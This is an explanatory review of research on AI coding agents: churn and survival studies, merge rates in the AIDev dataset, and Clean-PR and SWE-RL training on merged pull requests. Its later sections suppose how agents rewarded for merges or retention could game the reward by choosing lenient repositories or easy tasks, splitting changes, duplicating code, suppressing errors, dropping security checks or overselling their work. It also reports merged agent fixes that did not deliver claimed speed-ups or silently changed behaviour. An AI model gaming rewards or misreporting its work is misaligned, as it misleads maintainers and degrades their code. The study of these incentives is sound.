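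Vendors exclude business accounts from training by default, which keeps out much of the usage driven by employer mandates. The main exceptions are companies that both make assistants and employ many developers. GitHub trains on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and Microsoft is among the companies that reportedly ranked staff by AI use. Microsoft also moved its engineers from Claude Code to Copilot's command-line tool, which may have given GitHub more of their sessions to train on. This doesn't show that tokenmaxxing at Microsoft affected a Copilot model, but Microsoft's usage data has a more direct route into training than a bank's or a retailer's.

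Even then, the quota would have to affect a large share of the data. In the example, if developers under the quota supplied a tenth of the reactions and everyone else behaved normally, the overall acceptance rate for bad suggestions would rise from 10% to only 12.4%. The rate would pass the 25% threshold only if developers under the quota supplied more than 62.5% of the reactions.

Quotas could also affect A/B tests, which may include business accounts. Both models should have a similar share of developers under quotas, so the better one would usually still win. But its lead would be smaller, and a small test might not detect it.

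Employees and companies have disclosed information about quotas for tokens, adoption and spending. These disclosures show that some developers used AI just to be counted, but not whether they accepted worse code or whether any model learned from it. If Kiro logs acceptances, Amazon could use those records to investigate whether developers accepted worse code. When the KiroRank leaderboard closed on 29 May, the people who had been climbing it lost one reason to use the tool. If they had also been accepting code for show, their acceptance rate should have fallen in June, while the share of accepted code that they kept should have risen. Amazon could compare them with colleagues who had ignored the leaderboard.

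## What happens to code after it is accepted

Vendors that check whether developers kept accepted code usually do so within seconds, minutes or hours. Researchers who study repositories follow code for weeks or months after developers commit or merge it. Their results help show what a company would reward if it trained a model on retention.

### Measuring churn and survival

Churn is code that developers change or remove soon after it enters a repository. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) counts a line as churned if someone reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks of the push.

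Survival studies measure how long code lasts. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked the lines added by 2,802 merged pull requests until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. Most lines were still unchanged by then, so they count as having lasted at least that long. Such studies usually report a hazard ratio. If developers change 10 of every 1,000 untouched human-written lines in a given week, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they change 8 of every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines. A ratio below 1 therefore means that agents' code lasts longer.

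The software also has to find the same line in later versions of a file. Matching by line number is simple but unreliable, because a comment inserted at the top of the file pushes everything else down. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked 300 lines by hand in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They estimate that only 36% of the changes found by line number were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows each line through moves and renames.

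Even a real change may be trivial. In one project, a commit restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin so that they would pass an automatic style check. Only 17 of those changes altered the code's structure, but a study that counts every edit would record all 128.

Researchers identify agents' pull requests by branch names such as `codex/`, bot accounts and co-author lines. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests identified this way and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 89% of them, while people had written all the substantive code in 6%. An estimated 5.5% of the pull requests classed as human showed signs that AI had written the code or the description. Accepted completions leave no such signs, so the "human" code in these studies probably includes many of them. Comparing agent code with "human" code therefore can't show how long completions last.

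A few huge pull requests can also largely determine the result. *Will It Survive?* gives the example of a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does.

### GitClear's yearly figures

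Harding is the chief executive of GitClear and Kloster its chief technology officer. GitClear sells code analytics, so it benefits when companies worry about the quality of their code. Its figures come from commercial customers and popular open-source projects, and they show what share of changed lines fell into each category:

| Report | Year of the code | Churned | Copied | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
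| January 2024 | 2020 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| | 2021 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 24.8% |
| | 2022 | 4.0% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 16.9% |
| October 2025 | 2022 | 3.3% | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| | 2025 | 5.1% | 16.9% | 6.9% |

A copied line appears in several files or functions within one commit. A moved line goes unchanged to another file or function, often when developers reorganise code for reuse.

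The first report fitted a curve to the four earlier years and projected that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024. GitClear's later *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* reports 5.1% for 2025. It also gives a lower churn rate for 2022 than the first report did, so the two sets of figures don't form one series. Over three years in the later set, churn rose by about half and copied lines by about three quarters, while moved lines fell by two thirds.

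GitClear's figures on duplication are even harder to reconcile. Its 2025 report covered 211 million lines, according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*. The trade publication LeadDev wrote that GitClear had found that blocks of five or more lines duplicating adjacent code rose eightfold during 2024. In its next large study, of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, GitClear found that duplication had risen by 81% since before AI tools spread, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). An eightfold rise in one year is inconsistent with an 81% rise overall, so GitClear must have changed its method or its sample.

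The 2026 study also found that moved lines had fallen by 70% and changes to code untouched for over a year by 74%. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause had become 47% more common. LeadDev's article gives no figure for churn but quotes Harding as encouraged that churn had increased "only somewhat".

These trends may well be partly due to AI, but they don't establish the cause. The yearly totals combine code from people and assistants, and could also change because GitClear gained different customers or teams came under more pressure to ship. Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use. But they assumed the usage figures (0% in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023), and almost anything else that grew quickly over those years would also correlate strongly with churn.

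In January 2026 GitClear compared developers directly, using activity data from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) covers 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025. "Diff Delta" is GitClear's own score for durable, substantial changes to code.

| Per week | Non-users | Regular AI users | Heaviest AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
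| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of Diff Delta (calculated) | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

People who used AI more produced larger amounts of both durable code and churn. The ratio of churn to durable code was more than twice as high for regular users as for non-users. It was lower for the heaviest users than for regular users, although that group was small.

Harding doesn't attribute most of the difference in output to AI. Senior engineers and startup developers tend to adopt the tools early and already write more code, and developers may use AI more in weeks when they are busy programming anyway. Regular users' output had risen by about 25% from a year earlier, far less than the fourfold gap between them and non-users. The same differences between developers could explain some of the churn, since startups that often change their product plans rewrite a lot of code whether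 or not AI wrote it.

### Agents and people in the same projects

A better comparison is between agents' code and human code in the same project. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared the two in 182 open-source projects, following lines added between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines changed at a similar rate to human lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). The raw survival rate was higher for agents' lines (75.8% against 65.6%), but those lines were newer on average and so had had less time to change.

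The reasons for the changes differed more. Agents' lines received corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate than human lines (interval 2% to 108%), or 49% higher in a second statistical model. By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Automatic scanners also found 14% more security weaknesses per line in agents' code, and the number of serious weaknesses per line was 51% higher.

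*Will It Survive?* covers pull requests merged before August 2025 in 215 projects. When every pull request counts equally, lines written by agents lasted longer than lines written by humans in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). The ratio is 0.91 if every line counts equally instead, and the difference is not statistically significant.

The later re-examination tracked the same code more accurately and analysed it in many more ways. The first two rows below come from *Will It Survive?* and the others from the re-examination. An asterisk marks a ratio statistically distinguishable from 1.

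| Compared with human code in | What counts equally | Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same project | pull requests | 0.76* | 0.95 |
| the same project | lines | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| all projects | pull requests | 0.72* | 1.19 |
| all projects | lines | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| all projects | blocks of adjacent lines | 0.83 | 1.56* |

Devin's code appears to last slightly longer than human code in one row and to change much sooner in the next. The main reason is a single pull request of 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the data. Developers had changed less than 5% of it by the end of 2025. Its size gives it much more influence on a count of lines than on a count of blocks or pull requests.

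Statistical significance is also easy to overstate, because one commit can change thousands of lines in the same project. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across all projects. When they treated every line as independent, they found that Devin's code changed sooner in 15 analyses. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only three, no more than they would expect by chance. When they compared code only within the same project, they found no difference in any of the 22 analyses. But only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so this comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly threefold or more.

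The result for the other four agents is more consistent. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. Copilot accounts for most of the effect. Timing may also matter, because these agents' pull requests were typically merged about two months later than the human ones. When *Will It Survive?* compared only code merged into the same project in the same month, the ratio was 0.96, with a wide interval from 0.74 to 1.24.

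*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measures churn differently, dividing follow-up commits by the number of lines in the pull request. Two follow-ups to a 50-line change therefore count ten times as much as two to a 500-line change. Claude Code had the lowest churn by this measure, but its median pull request was 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Without dividing by size, it had only negligibly fewer follow-ups than people did. Kraishan also counted reverts within 90 days, which are a clearer sign of failure. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's.

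*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He, Miller and colleagues, examines whole projects instead of individual lines, using 807 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor. As Xia and Miller summarise it, development sped up temporarily, but code complexity and warnings from automatic checks rose persistently and eventually slowed the projects down. Code can contribute to this slowdown even if nobody changes it, so a study of how long code survives could miss the effect.

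### Why the results differ

Some of these findings are compatible. Churn can rise across the industry while agents' code lasts as long as human code in the same project, particularly if people are also using completions or working faster. Bug fixes can be more common in agents' code without raising the overall rate of change, because fixes are a small share of all changes. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' lines were less likely to change through restyling or release work, which offsets some of the extra fixes.

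The finding about bug fixes is less certain than the one about overall change because it depends on software that labels the purpose of each commit. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their own data, agents' code had a 32% lower rate of corrective changes when commits were labeled mainly by keywords, and a 37% higher rate when language models labeled them. Neither difference was statistically significant. This doesn't refute Xia and Miller's finding. Their labels agreed with a person's far better than the keyword labels did, though they checked only 100 commits. Their study also covers newer agents and projects that used agents regularly.

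Results also vary widely between projects. In one project in the re-examination, 17% of agents' lines had changed, compared with 93% of human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. Xia and Miller found that agents' code tended to change sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a relative rate of change about 6% higher. They didn't assign review at random, so other habits of those projects could explain the difference.

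### Retention as a reward

Retention checks, such as GitHub's count of accepted and retained characters, catch code that developers soon delete. They are much worse at telling good code from bad among the code that remains. Take three invented functions of 20 lines each, all accepted on the same day:

| Function | What happens next | Retention after 10 minutes | Retention after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
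| Crashes when run | the developer deletes it at once | 0% | 0% |
| Gets some leap years wrong | nobody opens it again | 100% | 100% |
| Exports data correctly | the team adds a second file format, changing 8 lines | 100% | 60% |

Ten minutes after acceptance, the faulty date function and the correct export function receive the same reward, but after a month the faulty one receives more. This difference may last for decades, because the date function treats every fourth year as a leap year, which gives the right answer from 1901 to 2099.

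Useful code often changes. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code fixed a defect. About half added or adapted functionality. An agent may also change its own code. Devin typically did so within three days, and 14 of 20 sampled commits of this kind continued the original task or a series of similar ones. Under a retention reward, such changes would count against the first version.

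Whether code changes also depends heavily on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files changed by agents would change again. A model given the code itself scored 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler model scored 0.78 using only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months. A file that changes often will probably change again even if the agent's work on it was excellent.

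An agent rewarded for long-term retention could increase its reward by creating new files instead of editing frequently changed ones. In the re-examination, lines in files created by the same pull request changed at little more than half the rate of other lines. Duplicating code could also increase the reward. If an agent writes a fifth copy of a date parser and nobody notices, all five copies survive. If a developer later combines them into one, most of the deleted lines count as failures, even though the change improves the project. Code that suppresses errors is also more likely to survive, because a crash would have given someone a reason to look at it. GitClear found that both duplication and error suppression were increasing, but its data don't connect either trend to retention rewards.

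Companies that check code early avoid penalising it for being extended later, but they miss faults that take time to appear. Vendors usually wait only a short time, and few teams will have started extending the code by then, so the more common mistake is probably to reward code with a fault that nobody has noticed. Waiting two weeks might not help much once code has been merged. In *Will It Survive?*, only 8% to 12% of lines had changed after two weeks, and human code was in the middle of that range.

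## What merge rates measure and how merged pull requests train models

Someone decides whether to merge an agent's code long before anyone can see how well it lasts. In public projects anyone can look up that decision, so researchers use merge rates to compare agents, and model developers use merged pull requests as training data. Both uses assume that merged code is generally better than rejected code. That is probably true, but whether code is merged also depends on the project, the task and who has permission to merge.

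### The AIDev dataset

Most published merge rates for agents come from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the first version, built by searching for signs that five agents leave behind. The last column of the table follows *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a later version.

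| Agent | Sign in the pull request | Account that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name starts with `codex/` | the user's |
| Cursor | branch name starts with `cursor/` | the user's |
| Claude Code | text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | the user's |
| GitHub Copilot | branch name starts with `copilot/`, and the account is Copilot's | a bot's |
| Devin | the account is `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | a bot's |

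A developer can remove some of these signs by renaming the branch or deleting the co-author line, and the pull request then counts as human-written. Li and colleagues also point out that people mostly run Cursor and Claude Code on their own computers, so GitHub shows only part of what those agents do.

The first version of the AIDev dataset held 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. Codex had opened 90% of them, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks earlier. By 1 August the total was 932,791 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). The version that Qi and colleagues used runs to late October and has 2.7 million. Most studies keep only pull requests from projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). In August that left 33,596, the subset that Siddiq and colleagues searched for security work.

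### Why the rates can't rank the agents

Four studies based on AIDev report quite different merge rates for the same agents. Li and colleagues looked at projects with more than 500 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covered 489 Python projects. Qi and colleagues studied only performance fixes, which make software faster or reduce its memory use.

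| Merged | Li, of all opened | Li, of closed (calculated) | Pinna, of closed | Mazloomzadeh, of closed (calculated) | Qi, of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65% | 75% | 78% | 90% | 73% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 72% | 76% | 73% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 62% | 38% | 30% |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 68% | 69% | 50% |
| People | 77% | 83% | | | |

Codex comes first or ties for first in every column, but Cursor's rate ranges from 42% to 75%.

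Copilot has the lowest merge rate when all opened pull requests are counted, but it overtakes Devin when only closed ones are. About 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open when Li and colleagues collected the data, compared with 3% of Devin's. Qi and colleagues found that Devin often closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, which probably explains much of the difference. If a maintainer ignores a pull request from each agent, Devin's soon counts as a rejection, while Copilot's stays open and is left out of the rate for closed pull requests.

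Agents also do different kinds of work. In Pinna and colleagues' data, people merged 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. At those rates, an agent whose pull requests were 80% documentation and 20% features would have a merge rate of 79%, while an equally good agent with the reverse mix would have a rate of 69%.

In practice, the mix of tasks is much less extreme. Documentation made up between 9% and 17% of each agent's pull requests, so differences in its share could change a merge rate by little more than one percentage point. Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor, but merge rates also differ widely between agents on the same type of task. For bug fixes, the merge rate was 83.0% for Codex, 80.4% for Cursor and 45.6% for Devin.

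A bigger complication is that the developer who runs an agent can often merge its work herself. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from that developer's account. Among merged performance fixes, she merged her own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot and Devin open pull requests as bots, so a person other than the listed author had to merge them.

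Developers who merge their own agent's work tend to do so quickly. Of 306 such performance fixes, they merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those have no written comment from a person. In one case, Codex tried to make zooming in the audio library wavesurfer.js reuse stored frequency data. The owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening the pull request. The new code checks for a stored value but never saves one, so it keeps recalculating the frequencies.

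This can't explain Cursor's 42%, since Cursor's users can merge their own pull requests too. The projects matter as well. Qi and colleagues looked at how many of its earlier agent pull requests a repository had merged before each performance fix arrived:

| Repository's earlier merge rate for agents | Merge rate for the new fix |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| 40% to 91% | 57% |
| over 91% | 84% |

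Repositories also merged a larger share of fixes from familiar agents, accepting 37% from an agent they had never seen and 70% from one whose work they had merged at least 20 times. Part of this difference may be earned trust, because a team that has merged 20 good fixes has reason to expect another. But some repositories merge nearly everything and others close nearly everything, which may also explain part of the difference.

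The comparison with people has the same problem. Qi and colleagues found that 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged in five busy repositories. Most of the agents' requests were Devin's. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. Unlike bot accounts, people could merge their own work without waiting for approval.

Reviewers approved agents' work less often, though, at 35% compared with 53% for people. One pair of pull requests suggests that the code isn't always the reason. In the project crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in a prompt. The only response was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved it in seven minutes, and the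 developer merged it seven minutes later. A dataset of outcomes would record the same edit once as a failure and once as a success.

### What lies behind a merge or a rejection

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 closed pull requests, along with their comments, test results and later commits. Each pull request had at least one comment from a person.

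| Outcome | What the record shows | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353) | clear failure by the agent | 126 | 35.7% |
| | workflow reason, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| | no visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |
| Merged (364) | no visible feedback loop or reviewer's edits | 288 | 79.1% |
| | agent revised its work after feedback | 28 | 7.7% |
| | reviewer added commits | 28 | 7.7% |
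| | unclear | 20 | 5.5% |

A clear failure means that tests or other automatic checks failed, or that a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Some of the unexplained rejections were presumably failures too, so the true share of rejections due to failures is between 36% and 69%. Even at 69%, about three in ten rejections were unrelated to faults in the code.

The 79.1% is harder to interpret because a pull request with no visible feedback loop may have been right the first time, or nobody may have looked closely. The rates also differ greatly by agent. No feedback loop appeared in 165 of 167 Codex merges, compared with 11 of 49 Copilot merges. When a reviewer adds commits, the merged code is partly the reviewer's work, but a merge rate still counts the whole pull request as the agent's.

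Performance fixes are unusual in that anyone can check them independently by timing the old and new versions of the code. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged fixes at three workload sizes. A fix passed if it made the code at least 5% faster at the largest size and achieved any specific speed-up claimed in its pull request. Only ten pull requests included such a claim. Eighteen fixes passed, three made the code faster but fell short of the claimed speed-up, and nine showed no real gain or made it slower.

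The tests that came with the fixes rarely helped. Of the 28 sets of tests that would run on the old code, 17 passed without the fix, so they couldn't have shown whether it did anything. In one unmerged pull request from Copilot's agent, for example, the test allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 0.04 milliseconds.

Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes changed the software's behavior in ways not mentioned in the description. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different answer on inputs that the function was supposed to handle. For instance, a faster search in a Java library could no longer find an entry if the program had added its entries in descending order, which nobody had tested.

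The failure rate of nine in 30 may be higher than the general rate, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to build and time, which favours small changes whose gains easily disappear. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had a reported measurement, and reproduced the claim in six. They warn against comparing six of 23 with 18 of 30, which would be weak evidence that maintainers recognise good fixes because the rejected fixes were selected and timed differently, often on workloads that an AI agent had made up.

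There is better evidence that maintainers respond to the code itself. The researchers took 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes. When asked which fix it would merge, a Claude model picked the merged one in 33 pairs. It tended to prefer changes that replaced existing code over those that added new machinery, such as another cache. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones. The model may have seen some of these public decisions in training, and some merged fixes may have improved during review, so the result probably overstates how well it can predict merges from the original code. Still, when the agent and repository are the same, merge decisions do seem to reflect quality to some extent.

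In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran the code scanner SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 bug-fix pull requests were merged. Their counts for each agent add up to 190 merges, or 16%, that introduced at least one new problem. Most were maintainability problems, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, but the scanner also reported 48 likely bugs. The most common of these was a call with the wrong number of arguments, which usually crashes a Python program when it reaches that line.

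Data from Cynthia and colleagues support the claim that merged code can contain problems a free scanner would find. They conclude more broadly that merging is not a reliable sign of quality, but they didn't scan rejected pull requests or those written by people. The study therefore can't show whether merging filters out the worst code or whether people do any better. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, and found that the agents' were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs.

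In 2026, METR asked maintainers whether they would merge agent-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some human-written patches that the projects had merged. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected patches might have needed only another round of work.

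In October 2026, Cognition, which makes Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. Because the models attempt the same tasks, their scores avoid most of the problems with merge rates on GitHub, but they depend on how well the grading reproduces a maintainer's judgement.

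### Turning pull requests into training data

A merged pull request is attractive as training data because it pairs a description of a problem with a change that solved it, often across several files. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Clean-PR, a method that turns pull requests into examples for a model to imitate. They started with 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 public repositories and kept about one in eight.

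| Step | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Collect public pull requests | 16,408,886 |
| Remove unsuitable ones and convert the rest into checked edits | 3,050,939 |
| Keep those that change at most five source files | 2,751,937 |
| Apply limits on format and length | 2,585,778 |
| Keep at most 2,000 from any one repository | 2,015,708 |

The first cut removed by far the most pull requests. About 38% of the original pull requests had no suitable source code changes in the 12 programming languages covered, 25% appeared to come from bots, and 25% were marked neither "merged" nor "approved". The original code or the change was missing from 14%, and 4% failed a later check. These groups overlap. Because the rule accepts pull requests with either mark, a few of the final two million may never have been merged.

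The software then rewrote each change, because Git normally describes an edit by line number, which is as unreliable for training a model as for tracking how long code survives. Clean-PR instead gives the text to find and its replacement. To repair the faulty leap-year function, an edit might replace `return year % 4 == 0` with `return calendar.isleap(year)`. If the text to find appeared more than once in the file, the software added neighbouring lines until the passage was unique. It then applied the edit to the old file and discarded the example unless the result matched the new file exactly.

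Many pull request descriptions contain little more than "Fixes #123", so the software also looks up that issue and adds its text. The model can then learn to turn a user's complaint into a code change, which is closer to what an agent has to do.

Zhu and colleagues mid-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the resulting 17.7 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on about 75,000 examples of three smaller tasks: choosing the files to change, finding the right place in them, and writing the edit. Some examples included irrelevant files so that the model would learn to leave them alone. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in two versions of SWE-bench.

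| Model | Lite (300 problems) | Verified (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared by an older method, then fine-tuning | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Clean-PR, then fine-tuning | 24.3% | 30.6% |

These scores are modest, since the best systems had passed 70% on the Verified version by mid-2025, according to Li and colleagues. But adding Clean-PR's data to the same fine-tuning raised the score by 13 percentage points on both versions, so models can learn something useful from merged pull requests.

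It is less clear that being merged makes these pull requests useful. The older method also removed pull requests that nobody had merged or approved, and it scored ten points lower on the Verified version, so the difference must come from something else, such as the format or the other filters. In a smaller test on Python alone, going back to Git's line numbers cut the score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues cut it to 25.7%. None of these comparisons varies the merge rule. To measure the rule's value, Zhu and colleagues would have to train a second model on an equal number of rejected pull requests, prepared in the same way.

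### Agent work that passes as human

Clean-PR tries to exclude bots, but it recognises them only by username. It looks for names that begin or end with "bot" and for a list of known services, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to software libraries. This works for traditional bots but can't detect Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, because they use their owners' accounts.

Those three agents opened 91% of the pull requests in the first version of AIDev and 71% of those in the later subset from popular projects. Devin's account name ends in `[bot]`, so the published rule for names that end in "bot" would miss even Devin unless the software handles the closing bracket separately. The rule might miss Copilot's agent for the same reason when it appears as `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`.

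The number of agent-written examples in Clean-PR depends mainly on the dates of its pull requests. The first version of AIDev contains about 415,000 agent pull requests from user accounts, equal to 2.5% of the 16.4 million pull requests that Zhu and colleagues started with. By October 2025, AIDev had collected 2.7 million agent pull requests, equal to about 16% of that starting number. A company that builds a similar dataset from newer pull requests will have a much bigger problem with agent-written examples.

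A username filter is also a poor way to keep reviewed code, because it discards the agent code more likely to have been reviewed by a second person. It catches only bot accounts, which need someone else to merge their work. A developer running Codex under her own username can merge its work herself within minutes, and the filter treats that code as human-written.

AIDev's search terms, which cover branch names and co-author lines as well as usernames, would catch many pull requests from user accounts, but they would miss completions and any pull requests from which developers had removed these signs.

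### Imitating merged code and rewarding a merge

Clean-PR trains the model on pairs of a problem x and a merged change y*. Training raises log π(y* | x), the log-probability the model assigns to the change given the problem. The model learns what successful contributions look like, but it never submits its own during training, so it gets no feedback on them.

SWE-RL, which Meta researchers published in 2025, comes closer to a reward for merging. The model writes a patch for a problem from a past pull request, and a program compares its text with the patch that the project merged. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how similar the two patches are, and a patch in the wrong format gets −1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Like the similarity rewards for completions, this one can give a low score to a correct patch that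 differs from the merged one.

With a true merge reward, the agent would open a real pull request and receive 1 if it were merged and 0 if it were rejected.

| Method | What the model does in training | What training favours | Who judges the model's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-PR | predicts a past change | the change that people merged or approved | nobody |
| SWE-RL | writes a patch for a past problem | text like the merged patch | a text-comparison program |
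| Merge reward | opens a new pull request | whatever gets merged | whoever decides on the request |

No company appears to have described a system of the third kind, so what an agent trained this way would learn can only be inferred from the merge data. Cursor's training on whether edits persist is the nearest published equivalent, although an edit can persist on a developer's computer without reaching a pull request. GitHub would be well placed to try such a system, since it runs Copilot's agent and hosts the pull requests.

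### What a merge reward would teach besides better code

An agent that could choose where to work would do well to pick lenient repositories. Suppose it sends half its performance fixes to repositories that merge 33% of them and half to repositories that merge 84%, the two extremes in Qi and colleagues' data. Its overall merge rate is 58.5%. If it sends nine in ten to the lenient group, the rate rises to about 79%, even though its code is exactly the same. (This assumes that the repositories would treat the extra fixes as they treated the earlier ones.)

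Most agents don't have that freedom. According to Siddiq and colleagues, maintainers assign issues to Copilot's agent, whereas Devin can explore a codebase and select tasks. When someone else picks the repository, a lenient one doesn't by itself push the model in any direction, but the model learns very little from it, because good and bad attempts earn the same reward.

Lenient repositories are a bigger problem for imitation. If an agent sends 1,000 fixes to each group and a company trains on the merged ones, the lenient group supplies 840 examples and the strict group 330, so about 72% of the training data comes from lenient projects. Clean-PR's cap of 2,000 examples per repository stops one huge project from dominating, but it doesn't correct this imbalance.

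An agent that can choose its tasks has a similar incentive to prefer easy ones. Documentation changes are merged more often than performance work, so an agent could raise its average by fixing spelling mistakes instead of slow database queries. It could also split a 400-line change into four 100-line changes, which could earn four rewards instead of one and may be easier to get merged. The median merged performance fix changed 90 lines, compared with 159 for rejected ones.

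Some of what a model learned from merged pull requests would be good practice. Maintainers often have sound reasons to prefer a small change that replaces old code to a large one that adds another layer. But a preference for fewer new lines could discourage safety checks. The fix for log injection adds a line and changes nothing an ordinary user would notice. An agent that left it out would have a slightly smaller pull request and, if the reviewer wasn't thinking about attackers, the same chance of a merge.

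The reward would do little to encourage testing claims. In Qi and colleagues' data, the merge rate was 51% for fixes that came with a performance test and 58% for fixes without any test changes, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejected cases. The nine merged fixes that didn't really speed up the code would have earned the full reward.

So far there is little sign that overselling a pull request in its description helps get it merged. Within each of the three largest agents, neither longer descriptions nor more enthusiastic wording was associated with a higher merge rate. However, those agents mostly followed fixed templates. An agent under training would try many more ways of writing a description than the data contain, so it might still learn to oversell its work.

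Li and colleagues found that Copilot's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. If maintainers rely on those reviews when deciding what to merge, rewarding merges would partly train one GitHub product to satisfy another, and could reinforce mistakes that both miss.

Timing would distort the reward as well. Half of the merged performance fixes were merged within about an hour, but a typical rejection took a day, and a quarter of rejections took more than a week. After one hour, the decided cases would be roughly 306 merges and 106 rejections, a merge rate of 74%, compared with a final rate of 57%. A company that updated its agent every few hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would therefore train on data that overrepresented merges.

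## How assistant-written code returns as training data

Assistant-written code can reach a future model through pull requests, but model makers also copy whole public repositories, including code that developers committed without a pull request. Vendors publish little about how they collect code, but the makers of several open datasets describe their process step by step.

### From a suggestion to a training set

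Suppose a developer accepts the faulty leap-year function in March 2025 as part of a file of date utilities, then uploads the file to a public repository before 7 August 2025. The file would meet the cutoff for The Stack v3, a collection of GitHub code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the crawler copied the latest commit on each repository's main branch without the commit history. If the developer's commit message named Claude as a co-author, the dataset would not include that credit.

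The file then has to pass a series of filters to reach the training version:

| Filter | What it removes or changes | The leap-year file |
|---|---|---|
| Size and type | binary files and files over 5 megabytes | stays |
| Licence | files with a restrictive licence | stays, even if it has no licence |
| Near-duplicates | all but one of a group of files that overlap by about 70% or more | stays, unless the whole file is a near copy |
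| Form | files with very long lines, few letters or large blocks of encoded data | stays |
| Auto-generation | files with a marker that software produced them | stays |
| Personal information | names, passwords and similar details, which it replaces with placeholders | stays |

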